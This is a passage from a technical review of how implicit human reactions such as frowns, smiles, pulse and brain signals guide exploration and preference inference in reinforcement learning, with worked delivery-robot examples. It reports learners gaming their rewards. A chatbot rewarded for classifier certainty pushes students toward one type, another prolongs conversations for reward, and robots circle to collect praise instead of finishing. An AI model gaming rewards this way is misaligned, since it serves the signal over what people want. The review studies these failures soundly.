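| Method | What the feedback affects | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Choices | Passed all four tests | Passed all four tests |
| Control sharing | Choices | Passed all four tests | Passed all four tests |
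| Q augmentation | Choices and learning | Passed three | Passed all four, but scored significantly lower than the two above |
| Reward shaping | Learning | Passed three | No significant change from learning without feedback |

These results are for the best value of k that Knox and Stone tried. Action biasing and control sharing were also less sensitive to a badly chosen k, which matters because nobody knows the best value for a new task in advance. They conclude that feedback helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly, and helps less when it alters the learner's updates more. Reward shaping, which researchers had usually proposed for this purpose, influences exploration only indirectly, by changing the reward.

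The ranking may not hold for every learner. In their 2010 experiments on mountain car, reward shaping was the only one of the eight methods to consistently improve final performance when the starting estimates were high. They also tried turning the feedback into a potential for each state, which would leave the best policy unchanged, but this had little effect. They suggest the trainers' feedback contained information about which action was better in a given state, but little about which states were good to be in.

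Trainers gave all of this feedback explicitly, pressing one button for good behaviour and another for bad, and pressing repeatedly for emphasis. Applying the result to frowns or brain signals is therefore an extrapolation, but a plausible one. Implicit signals contain more errors, so keeping errors out of the learned values should matter more.

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) provides some support from simulated observers that behaved more realistically. The observers only judged actions good or bad, sometimes gave no response, and usually responded a step or two late. In a small maze, reward shaping sped up learning when feedback was immediate, but gave no advantage when it was late. A version of action biasing learned fastest in both cases. Part of its advantage may have come from handling delay by spreading each response over several recent moves, while the reward-shaping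 learner just added the response to the reward.

### How guidance fades out

If feedback influenced every choice indefinitely, the system could learn the right values without acting on them. Most methods therefore reduce its influence over time. In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied k by 0.98 after each episode (one attempt at the task), so k fell to half its initial value after about 34 episodes and to 13% after 100. The methods that faded feedback gradually were among the best of the eight tested. Akinola and colleagues instead faded a guide policy. It began with an 80% chance of controlling each episode, and this chance fell steadily, reaching zero halfway through training.

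Fading the feedback also makes it less of a problem if the observer leaves. Arakawa and colleagues stopped all feedback after 30 episodes. A learner that depended on feedback alone stopped improving, but the one with fading feedback kept improving using the task reward.

However, a fixed schedule takes no account of whether the system still needs help. If a person returns after a month to point out a new problem, k may be close to zero. Knox and Stone addressed this in 2012 by letting the influence of feedback depend on where the person had recently given it. The learner divides the possible situations into overlapping regions and keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each, called a trace. The trace rises when a person gives feedback there and decays when they don't. The weight in any situation is

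k = c · (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

Here e is the list of traces, f describes how strongly the current situation belongs to each region, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the entries in f, and c is the largest weight allowed. The fraction is an average of the traces, weighted towards the most relevant regions. If someone has just criticised the delivery robot at the fork, the fraction might be 0.9 there and 0.05 at a distant kerb, so the feedback has a strong effect at the fork and almost none at the kerb.

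This allowed a trainer to intervene partway through learning. With both action biasing and control sharing, learners did better on average with the trainer than without, and training from the start helped more than training that began after 20 or 25 episodes. Late training still built on what the learner had already learned alone. In three of four comparisons it did better than starting from scratch with a trainer, and in the fourth about as well. But there were only three runs of each kind, and the trainer was again one of the authors.

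Scholten and colleagues linked the size of each correction to how uncertain the learner was. Their policy network produces ten suggestions for each situation, and the spread among them measures its uncertainty. In the simplest case, with one number to adjust, the correction grows with

G = (variance of the suggestions) / (variance of the suggestions + variance of the feedback)

G is 0.8 if the suggestions vary four times as much as the feedback, and 0.2 if they vary a quarter as much. Guidance therefore fades first in the situations the learner has mastered. The researchers also set a minimum size for corrections, partly because people get frustrated when their feedback has no visible effect. The minimum also ensures that feedback still has some effect when the network is confident but wrong.

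### Human Guided Exploration

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) separates guidance from learning more completely. Its method, Human Guided Exploration, is for tasks where designers specify a goal state for the robot to reach, such as a stack of blocks, but don't write a detailed reward for the steps along the way.

The robot keeps a record of the states it has visited. From time to time, a person looks at two of them and picks the one closer to the goal. These comparisons train a goal selector, which estimates the distance d(s, g) from any state s to the goal g. The robot then picks a visited state to return to, with probability

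P(s) = exp(−α · d(s, g)) / Σ exp(−α · d(s′, g)), summed over every visited state s′

The robot goes to that state using its current policy, acts at random for a while, and adds any new states to its record. As the record grows, it can start each new search closer to the goal.

The policy learns from these attempts without using the comparisons. If the robot tries to stack two blocks but leaves them side by side, it treats that arrangement as though it had been the goal. Its actions then become an example of how to put blocks side by side. This is called hindsight relabelling, a form of self-supervision because the robot produces its own training examples. A mistaken comparison can send the robot to explore in an unhelpful place, but the examples it collects there still correctly show how to reach the states it reached.

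How well this tolerates errors depends on α, which sets how much the robot trusts the goal selector. Suppose the robot has visited three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, but the last is actually the closest to the goal. With α = 1, the robot still picks that state about once in 28 attempts, so the error slows it down. With α = 3, it picks the state about once in 8,500 attempts, so a physical robot might never pick it.

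Torne and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. Four involved moving objects, including stacking blocks and operating a kitchen, and two involved navigating rooms or a maze. A program supplied the comparisons. The method eventually did as well as a version that always knew the best state to return to. It also beat a method that explored whatever was new, and one that used comparisons to learn a reward function. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the comparisons, the robot took longer but still succeeded.

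For the kitchen task, the researchers also collected comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries, who had no special training and could respond at any time of day. They suggested that each person answer 30 questions, which took less than two minutes on average. These people gave 2,678 answers, which led to better learning than either the program's comparisons or 1,670 answers from four people. The advantage over the four people could be due to the larger number of answers.

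A physical robot learned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere from about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, roughly one every nine minutes. Learning to draw took 150 comparisons over six hours. Both policies started with five demonstrations. This is very little feedback for a physical robot, and nobody had to watch it continuously. In simulation, asking more often sped up learning but required more answers overall, so the best rate depends on whether the robot's time or people's time is scarcer.

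The method trains a robot to reach its goal, regardless of how it gets there. If the delivery robot used it, a person's comparisons could help it find the gate, but the method wouldn't train it to avoid the wet ground on the way. The comparisons are also explicit feedback. A goal selector could perhaps learn instead from which of two moments drew the more positive reaction, but Torne and colleagues didn't test this.

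### Learning from drivers' pulses and smiles

A person's natural reactions can also help a system explore after the person has left. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recorded the pulse of four people as they each drove through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes. When someone is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers, which weakens the pulse there. The researchers trained a network to predict pulse strength from the driver's view of the road. It predicted weaker pulses when the car was close to walls or turning in tight spaces.

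A simulated car then learned to drive using a mixture of the task reward r and the predicted pulse p:

Reward = λ · r + (1 − λ) · p

The task was to drive fast, get far from the start, or reach a goal, and a crash subtracted 10 points and ended the attempt. Learning was faster with mixtures at λ around 0.25 than with either part alone. The prediction helped because it changed before a crash, while the penalty came only afterwards. It also worked better than a simple reward for keeping away from walls, which suggests that the network had learned more than distance from walls.

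This method adds the reaction to the reward, so the reaction partly sets the goal as well as guiding exploration. Suppose a parked car earns r = 0 and p = 0.9, while a moving one earns r = 1 and p = 0.7. With λ = 0.25, parking is worth 0.68 and driving is worth 0.78, so the car drives. With λ = 0.1, parking is worth 0.81 and driving only 0.73, so it stays parked. McDuff and Kapoor found that at low values of λ, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

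They also tried reducing the pulse's weight over time by setting λ to 1 − 1/N in the Nth episode. The first episode uses only the predicted pulse, the second weights the two parts equally, and by the fiftieth the pulse counts for 2%. The car then avoided crashes for longer than with a fixed λ of 0.25. This version is closer to pure guidance because the task reward eventually makes up almost all of the total reward, though what the car learned from the early rewards still has to wear off.

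*Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) used smiles in a similar way. Five people drove through a simulated maze for an average of 11 minutes each, told only to explore. Software measured how much they smiled, and a network learned to predict this from the view ahead. A second network had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. At each moment, the car added the imitation network's score for each steering angle to six times the predicted smile, and chose the angle with the highest total.

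Zadok and colleagues call the predicted smile a reward, but in this experiment they added it to the scores for actions, as in action biasing. There was no task reward to overrule it, however, and its weight didn't fade. They let each driving policy run for 2,000 seconds, restarting the car at a random place after every crash:

| Driving policy | Seconds before a crash | Area covered per drive (m²) | Area covered per second (m²) | Crashes |
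|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 | 108 | 14.2 | 230 |
| Imitation | 52.9 | 727 | 13.8 | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted smile | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.3 | 27 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 87.6 | 953 | 10.9 | 23 |

Zadok and colleagues interpret this as evidence that positive emotion encourages exploration. But the smile model covered more ground per drive than imitation alone because it crashed less often, not because it covered ground faster. People may simply have smiled more when the road ahead was open, and the study did not compare the smile model with one that just steers towards open space. They also chose the weight of six by running this experiment with several values, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

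They used the drives to collect images for training other networks. One network, which learned to divide a scene into objects, reached a given accuracy after about half as many drives when the images came from the smile-guided car instead of a car guided by imitation alone. Here the predicted smiles affected only exploration, because they helped determine which images the car collected, while separate labels determined what the network learned from them.

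### Implicit signals used only for exploration

Few experiments have used a live, implicit reaction to guide exploration without changing the reward. Two that did are Akinola and colleagues' brain-signal study and a demonstration by Arakawa and colleagues, in which a small wheeled robot learned to get through a physical maze while a camera read an observer's face. The robot treated a happy expression as approval and expressions such as anger, disgust or sadness as disapproval. It learned the maze even though the software confused approval and disapproval about 15% of the time. The paper reports no comparison with a robot that ignored the face, so it is unclear how much the expressions helped.

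There seem to be no such experiments from 2025 or 2026. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a model of human feedback and uses it to guide exploration, but the feedback is deliberate. The recent robot-arm studies by Kim and by Kim and colleagues use brain responses to errors, but add them to the reward. Santaniello and colleagues come closer. They also used decoded brain signals to decide which recorded attempts the robot should learn from most, but because the attempts were already over, the signals could not affect what the robot tried. Nobody appears to have repeated Knox and Stone's comparison by testing one implicit signal with all four of their methods.

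## How does a system explore to find out what a person wants?

A robot can explore to find out what its goal should be by choosing actions or questions based on how people are likely to react. This only works if people with different utility functions would react differently. When feedback instead guides a robot towards a task reward, the robot already has its goal and is finding out how to reach it.

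### Measuring what a reaction would reveal

Researchers often choose such actions by their expected information gain, which is how much the reaction would reduce the robot's uncertainty on average. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the robot's belief b:

H(b) = −Σ b(r) · log₂ b(r)

Here b(r) is the probability the robot gives to utility function r. Two equally likely utility functions have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain from an action a is

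EIG(a) = H(b) − Σ P(x | a) · H(bₓ), summed over every reaction x

P(x | a) is the overall probability of reaction x, and bₓ is what the robot would believe after seeing it, according to Bayes' rule.

Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to hypotheses A and B. Under A, the person minds the wet ground as much as ten extra steps, and under B they don't mind it. If the robot takes the wet path, the person smiles with probability 0.9 under B and 0.1 under A. A smile would raise the probability of B to 0.9, and no smile would raise the probability of A to 0.9. Either way, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. On the dry path, the person smiles with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses, so the robot would learn nothing from the reaction even though it can't predict it.

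Real facial expressions are rarely such clear evidence. If the probabilities of a smile on the wet path were 0.4 and 0.2, the expected gain would be only 0.035 bits, about a fifteenth as much.

### Acting on the likeliest guess

A robot that doesn't look for evidence can stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.7 but acts as though A were certain. It takes the dry path every day, and because both kinds of person react the same way to that path, its belief stays at 0.7. If the person doesn't mind wet ground, they wait four extra steps for every parcel.

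Occasionally acting at random would eventually expose the mistake, but *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) points out that this wastes trials on actions the evidence has nearly ruled out.

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is a middle way. Each time, the robot draws one utility function at random from its belief and acts as if that one were true. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the resulting rule, which is to take each action with the probability that it is the best one:

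P(a) = Σ b(r), summed over every r under which a is best

The robot now takes the wet path on about three days in ten. If the person smiles the first time, the robot's belief in B rises from 0.3 to 0.79, and it takes the wet path on most days. If the person doesn't smile, its belief in A rises to 0.95, and it takes the wet path less than one day in twenty. The robot explores less as it becomes more certain, without a preset schedule.

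*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves a limit on how much reward posterior sampling loses on average while it learns. The proof assumes that the learner observes its rewards, but the delivery robot sees only the person's face. Posterior sampling also never asks a question that would lower the person's utility, because it acts as if it already knew their utility function and so has no reason to ask.

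### Uncertainty that isn't worth reducing

Exploring wherever a person is hardest to predict can be uninformative, because some of that unpredictability is noise. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) had a system infer the penalties for mud, water and lava in a small grid from a simulated expert's demonstrations. The system chose where each demonstration started. One corner was a jail that nobody could leave, so all actions there were equally good and the expert chose among them at random. An earlier method, which started demonstrations where the expert's actions were least predictable, only ever started them in the jail. Choosing starting points by expected information gain avoided this problem and did better than choosing them at random.

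A system that explores wherever it is most uncertain can also learn more slowly than one that explores at random. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert who would rather have the treasure but recommends the path to a carrot because the treasure is so hard to reach. To interpret that advice, the system has to explore the paths as well as collect recommendations. In a simulated version, exploring wherever uncertainty was greatest took about 24,000 samples to reach a set standard, compared with 18,000 for random exploration. Their full method, which plans each round by how much it will reduce uncertainty and concentrates on behaviour that could still turn out to be best, took about 11,000. The methods differed much less in three smaller environments. Each sample included an action from the simulated expert,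 and no real person would put up with thousands of such requests.

Learning more about what a person wants doesn't always help a system decide what to do. Suppose the delivery robot thinks it equally likely that the person would walk 6 or 10 extra steps to avoid the wet ground. Finding out which is true would give the robot one bit of information but wouldn't change its choice, because the dry path is only 4 steps longer and the robot should take it in either case. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, identify a related weakness in methods that train language models by favouring answers that might be very good. They prove that these methods can keep losing reward at a steady rate for an extremely long time, because the comparisons they collect don't resolve the uncertainty that matters for improving the policy. Li and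 Yan propose a method that seeks comparisons that would help with this.

### Choosing which feedback to request

The same calculation can compare different kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot request whichever kind has the highest expected information gain, after allowing for how much of the person's time it takes. They tested a simplified version in eight simulated grids, with simulated people who never made mistakes. The robot could request a demonstration or ask which of two paths was better. Demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave lower losses than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

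A likely reason is that a comparison has only two possible answers, so it yields at most 1 bit, while a demonstration picks out one path from many. Later, the remaining utility functions mostly agree about the best path, so a demonstration would do little to distinguish them. The robot can still ask the person to compare two paths that those functions rank differently.

Choosing questions well could bring large gains for language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. The system used 100 variants of its reward model, a network that predicts people's judgements, and asked for a choice between the two answers on which the variants disagreed most. When the task was to label the sentiment of a comment, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive"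 and "Neutral."

This system used fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method that used 200,000. Better questions accounted for only part of the gain, because the system also updated the language model continuously, while the standard method collected all its choices using the original model. A larger language model trained on human feedback made the choices in place of people. It can't get tired or annoyed, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to thousands of questions chosen to be informative.

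### Testing people without asking

A robot can also provoke a reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated car to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention. It could edge into the driver's lane, brake in front of them or creep into an intersection. Its reward at each step was

[H(b before the reaction) − H(b after it)] + λ · (reward for ordinary driving)

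where λ sets how much ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, counts against information. Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car that tested them identified their state more accurately than one that only watched. Attentive drivers kept their distance when it braked or edged in, and distracted drivers came closer.

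The unknown here was the driver's attention rather than their utility, although the car's model represented distracted drivers as people who cared less about collisions. That may predict their driving well enough, but it would be a poor account of what they want. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) used probing to infer a driver's utility and found that it worked better than passive learning, but tested this only with simulated drivers.

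Real people may not react as the model predicts. *In the driver's mind* (2024) studied people in a simulator deciding whether to overtake while an automated car approached. The researchers found no evidence that changes in the oncoming car's speed affected these decisions, even when it braked hard for two seconds. Drivers may not have noticed the changes at that distance. A car that expected cautious drivers to respond would classify everyone as bold, and further tests would make it more confident in that error.

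These experiments also impose risks on people who haven't agreed to take part. Braking to see whether the driver behind is on the phone is most dangerous when they are. Sadigh and colleagues' car backed off when drivers seemed distracted, but λ only weighs safety against information, so a designer would need separate limits to forbid particular tests. The study didn't examine whether people would accept being tested. Testing could also change the behavior it is meant to measure, since Sadigh and colleagues warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

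*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) raises a similar concern about cars that question drivers, explain manoeuvres and adapt to drivers' responses. Earlier findings about drivers' behaviour may not apply to these cars, because those findings depend on how researchers elicited the behaviour.

Probing can also turn a natural reaction into a deliberate answer. If the delivery robot stops at the puddle every morning and points its camera at the window, the person will soon realise that it is waiting for a response. A shake of the head is then explicit feedback. It may be clearer than a frown, but the robot needs a different model to interpret it. The person might exaggerate to end the tests, or keep a straight face because they dislike being watched.

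### Rewarding a chatbot for learning about its user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to teach simulated students. Some students preferred hands-on activities, while others preferred to listen to explanations or stories. A second model read the conversation and estimated which kind of student was speaking. After each turn, the teacher earned

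curiosity reward = p(true type, after the turn) − p(true type, before it)

in addition to its usual reward for a good conversation. The researchers also tried rewarding the rise in the logarithm of this probability, and rewarding the probability itself. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared the results with conversations by a teacher trained without any curiosity reward:

| What earned the curiosity reward | Won on personalisation | Won on conversation quality |
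|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of the true type | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Rise in its logarithm | 74% | 57.5% |
| The probability itself | 63% | 40.5% |

All three versions adapted better to the student, but only one also improved the conversation. Rewarding the probability itself encouraged the teacher to prolong conversations, because every extra turn added more reward. The other two versions rewarded only changes in the probability. These changes add up to the difference between the first and last estimates, so extra turns alone add no reward.

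Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher for the second model's certainty, whether or not that model was right. This teacher did best with hands-on students and worst with the others. In one conversation, it kept proposing hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. The researchers suggest that it was trying to make the student look like one particular type. A reward for certainty, which Sadigh and colleagues' car also received, therefore needs a check against what the person actually wants.

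This check was easy because the researchers had assigned each student's type. With real users, developers would have to learn each person's type, probably by asking. A second test involved recommending exercise to simulated people with 20 attributes, five of which determined the right plan. The reported 88% success rate was achieved by a scripted adviser that chose its questions using a decision tree. This shows that a system can solve the task by asking good questions, but it doesn't show that the curiosity reward produces such a system.

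### Should the system just ask?

In the teaching task, the curiosity reward mostly taught the model to ask direct questions. After about 10,000 training steps, it was asking students in its first turn how they liked to learn. Direct questions help because the person knows what the system is trying to find out and can refuse to answer, and because it is clear what the answer refers to.

Asking also burdens the person. Suppose the delivery robot again thinks A and B are equally likely, and a question bothers the person as much as five extra steps. The table shows the average value to the person in two cases. In the first, the robot asks and the person answers accurately. In the second, the robot watches instead of asking, tries the wet path once, and then keeps to whichever path looks better.

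| What the robot does | First trip | Each later trip |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the dry path | −12 | −12 |
| Tries the wet path once and watches for a smile | −13 | −10.5 |
| Asks before the first trip | −15 | −10 |

Watching is better for fewer than five trips, and asking is better for more. With the weaker smiles of 0.4 and 0.2, later trips after watching would be worth −11.8, so it would take five of them to make up for the loss from the test. Asking therefore makes most sense when reactions are hard to read and the answer will be useful many times.

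The case against asking people what they want is strongest when a system makes many small decisions, because natural reactions take no extra effort. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* reports typical accuracies of 65% to 95% for decoding a single brain response. If the response perfectly distinguished two equally likely utility functions, decoding it would provide about 0.07 bits of information at 65% accuracy and 0.71 bits at 95%. The more accurate decoder might make many questions unnecessary, but it could also reveal opinions that people would have refused to share.

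People can also answer inaccurately. Someone may say they don't mind wet ground because they have never thought about it, or because they want to sound easy-going, and their reaction to the muddy parcel may be better evidence. But natural reactions can be ambiguous. If someone switches the robot off, they may mind the wet ground or have a baby asleep, and asking why could show which.

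## How do these uses differ from updating the policy directly?

A robot that updates its policy directly responds to a frown by making the preceding action less likely, without working out why the person frowned. To see the advantages and disadvantages of this, we can apply all three kinds of update to the same frown and then change the robot's surroundings.

### One frown, three updates

Suppose the delivery robot takes each path half the time. Today it takes the wet one, and the person at the window frowns.

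To update its policy directly, the robot counts the frown as a reward of −1. It keeps a preference θ for each path, and both start at 0. A softmax, which has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, turns the preferences into probabilities:

P(wet) = exp(θ_wet) / (exp(θ_wet) + exp(θ_dry))

The robot then takes a policy-gradient step, which moves the preferences in the direction that most increases expected reward. With a learning rate of 1, the changes are:

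- θ_wet changes by 1 × (−1) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5
- θ_dry changes by 1 × (−1) × (0 − 0.5) = +0.5

The probability of taking the wet path falls from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27.

If the frown only guides exploration, the robot adds the same −0.5 and +0.5 when it chooses a path, but leaves them out of what it learns. It also starts with a 0.27 chance of taking the wet path. Once it has tried both paths, it has learned from its task reward that the wet path is worth −8 and the other −12. It then takes the wet path 95% of the time even with the bias at full strength, and 98% once the bias has faded.

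To infer what the person wants, the robot needs an estimate of how reliably a frown indicates dislike. Suppose people who dislike wet ground frown with probability 0.8, and people who don't mind it frown with probability 0.2. If the robot initially considers dislike and indifference equally likely, a frown raises its belief in dislike to 0.8. Suppose people who dislike wet ground mind the crossing as much as ten extra steps. The 8-step wet path is then equivalent to 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 steps on average, so the robot takes the 12-step dry path.

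The two updates also differ if the robot crosses the wet ground again and the person watches without frowning. In the direct update, no reaction is a reward of 0, so the probability stays at 0.27, whereas in the inference it is evidence that cancels the frown and returns the belief in dislike to 0.5.

### When the ground dries or the robot moves

Now suppose the sun dries the ground, or the company sends the robot to another building with other paths.

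| What the robot did with the frown | The ground dries | The robot moves to another building |
|---|---|---|
| Updated its policy | Still takes the short path only 27% of the time | Has no learned preference between the new paths |
| Guided its exploration | Takes the short path 98% of the time | Has to learn how long the new paths are, and ignores puddles |
| Inferred a dislike of wet ground | Takes the short path | Goes round wet ground if the detour is shorter than 8 steps |

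The directly trained robot learned to avoid a turning, and it still avoids that turning after the water has gone. Nobody frowns at the robot now, but the absence of frowns doesn't change its policy. The robot that inferred a dislike of wet ground can recalculate its route, provided it has a map of the new building and can recognise a puddle.

This comparison is unfair to direct learning in one respect, because the policy could take the state of the ground as an input. If people then reacted to the robot on both wet and dry days, the same policy-gradient steps would teach it to take the short path only when the ground was dry. What it learned could also carry over to another building if its inputs described what lay ahead, such as "wet, four steps shorter", rather than where the robot was. Inference, in turn, transfers badly if the designer's list of possible wants includes "dislikes the left-hand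 path" but leaves out "dislikes wet ground".

The remaining difference is how much experience each approach needs. A robot that has learned that a person would walk up to 10 extra steps to avoid a puddle can work out that a 7-step detour is worth taking and a 15-step one is not. A policy updated directly needs examples of both cases, or has to generalise correctly from the ones it has seen.

### Four readings of the same signal

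A learner could treat the frown as a reward, an action value, an advantage or evidence, and one that chooses the wrong interpretation can fail badly on tasks with many steps.

If the frown is a reward, the robot adds it to the rewards that come later. It will accept a frown now if enough smiles follow.

TAMER, the system that predicts a trainer's approval of each action, treats the signal more like an action value. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead. The robot therefore has no need to add up future feedback, and can learn by ordinary supervised learning, as if each reaction were a label. After feedback h on action a in state s, it calculates

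error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts its prediction Ĥ to reduce the error. It then takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. If the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER makes no update, because the trainer may have stopped watching. TAMER stores a function, but that function amounts to a policy. It records which action the trainer approves of in each state and nothing about the purpose.

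Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) treats feedback as an advantage. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues designed it after finding that people judge an action against what they have come to expect (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in its first two attempts, and always passably in the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of that third attempt an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good.

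The person at the window would react in a similar way if their frowns followed the advantage. To them the wet path is worth −18 and the dry path −12, so the advantage of crossing the wet ground depends on what the robot usually does:

| The robot's habit | Advantage of the wet path | Advantage of the dry path |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the wet path | 0 | +6 |
| Takes each path half the time | −3 | +3 |
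| Always takes the dry path | −6 | 0 |

A robot that always crosses the wet ground would get no frowns, and one that has learned to go round would stop getting smiles.

COACH allows for this by changing the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where α is the learning rate, f is the feedback, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and ∇ gives the direction in which θ must move to raise that probability. For the delivery robot's single choice, this is the same step that took the probability from 0.5 to 0.27. On longer tasks, a standard learner of this kind has a component called a critic, which estimates whether each action turned out better than expected. In COACH, as Poole and Lee put it, the human replaces the critic.

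MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget them. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. It then drove forward, because TAMER had lowered its prediction for staying still to match the single, weaker reward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the test is better evidence of how each rule handles fading praise than of how ordinary users would fare.

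COACH can also misinterpret trainers' feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that it can behave suboptimally whether the feedback expresses a reward, an advantage or the correctness of the action. They proved that a modified version, which updates by episode, converges for all three types of feedback.

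A robot that treats the frown as evidence about a hidden utility function still faces this choice. It has to assume how likely each kind of person is to frown, and that may depend on the reward, the action value or the advantage. But it can assign probabilities to several of these assumptions instead of committing to one, although it then needs more reactions to reach a conclusion.

### How praise can stop a robot finishing

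Treating approval as reward can produce a robot that never completes its task. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) starts from the observation that trainers praise more than they criticise. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive feedback than negative, including eight whose programs could hardly play *Tetris*.

Suppose the person at the window likes watching the robot move around, and their reactions average +0.5 per step. Reaching the gate ends the trip, so the reactions stop. If the robot discounts each later step by 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, and it will deliver the parcel only if that is worth more than 50. Without discounting, circling is worth an infinite amount, so no reward for delivery is large enough. Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits.

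A test of this used feedback models from 19 people who had trained the car in the mountain-car task. When the learner maximized only immediate approval (γ = 0), it generally did well. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 1 all of them did. The failing learners collected more predicted approval than the successful ones.

In that experiment, people had trained a learner with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 online workers train a simulated robot to navigate a small grid, with γ set anywhere from 0 to 1 during training. Success again became rarer as γ rose. Some trainers did adapt by criticising more, but 35 of the 42, including half of those who had mostly criticised, still produced feedback models containing at least one loop whose total reward was positive.

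One remedy is to set γ to 0, which makes the reward a label on each action again, as in TAMER. Another is to let the task continue after the goal, so that a robot that reaches it returns to the start and can keep receiving approval. With that change, robots learned about as well with γ = 0.99 as with γ = 0.

Knox and Stone then used these robots for one of the few direct tests of whether a learned reward transfers better than learned approval of actions. They blocked the route near the goal for the robots that had mastered it. Of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99, 9 found another way, but none of those trained with γ below 0.9 did. When the robots started from each of ten squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 reached the goal every time. The far-sighted robots may have done better partly because they explored more of the grid during training. Still, the result fits the wet-ground example,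 since robots that learned feedback as a reward could sometimes use it to work out where to go, while those that learned it as a label learned only what to do along the way. Even so, 10 of the 19 failed the blocked-path test, a reminder that people's feedback often contains little about the goal.

The grid had only 30 squares, so the robot could recalculate the value of every square 40 times per step. With this method, it took an average of 93 steps to reach the goal for the first time. When Knox and Stone used a planner that only simulated routes from the robot's current position, as larger tasks usually require, the average was 272. The robot had learned to value the places where people had already praised it and tended to stay near them.

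All of this feedback came from buttons. Treating smiles detected by a camera as rewards could create the same loops, and a mostly negative signal would have the opposite effect. If the robot expects a frown at every step, its best plan is to end the trip as soon as possible, regardless of where the parcel ends up.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Similar loops can appear when people compare two pieces of behaviour instead of reacting to one. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the one with the larger total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier evidence that people instead prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to optimal. If so, an algorithm that appears to learn a reward function actually learns the optimal advantage, A*, which measures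 how much worse each action is than the best one available.

If the robot learns A* exactly, the mistake is harmless. A* is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for all others. For the person at the window, it is 0 for the dry path and −6 for the wet one. The highest total a robot can get is therefore 0, which it gets by taking the best action every time. Using A* as a reward also speeds up learning, because the robot can see at once whether an action was right. A* is the original reward with a potential added, where each state's potential is the most reward obtainable from there.

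Learned values contain errors, though, and it matters a great deal if they are all too high or too low by the same amount. Comparing two pieces of equal length can't rule out such a shift, because it reveals only the difference between them. The potentials cancel around any loop, so the exact values add up to the loop's true reward, which is −1 per step on dry ground. If the learned values are all 2 too high, a loop seems to earn 1 per step, and a robot that treats the values as rewards will never go to the gate. If they are all 2 too low, the 8-step wet path totals −6 − 16 = −22 and the 12-step dry path totals −24, so the robot crosses the wet ground to end the trip sooner. A robot that takes the action with the highest value in each state isn't affected, because the shift applies to every action equally.

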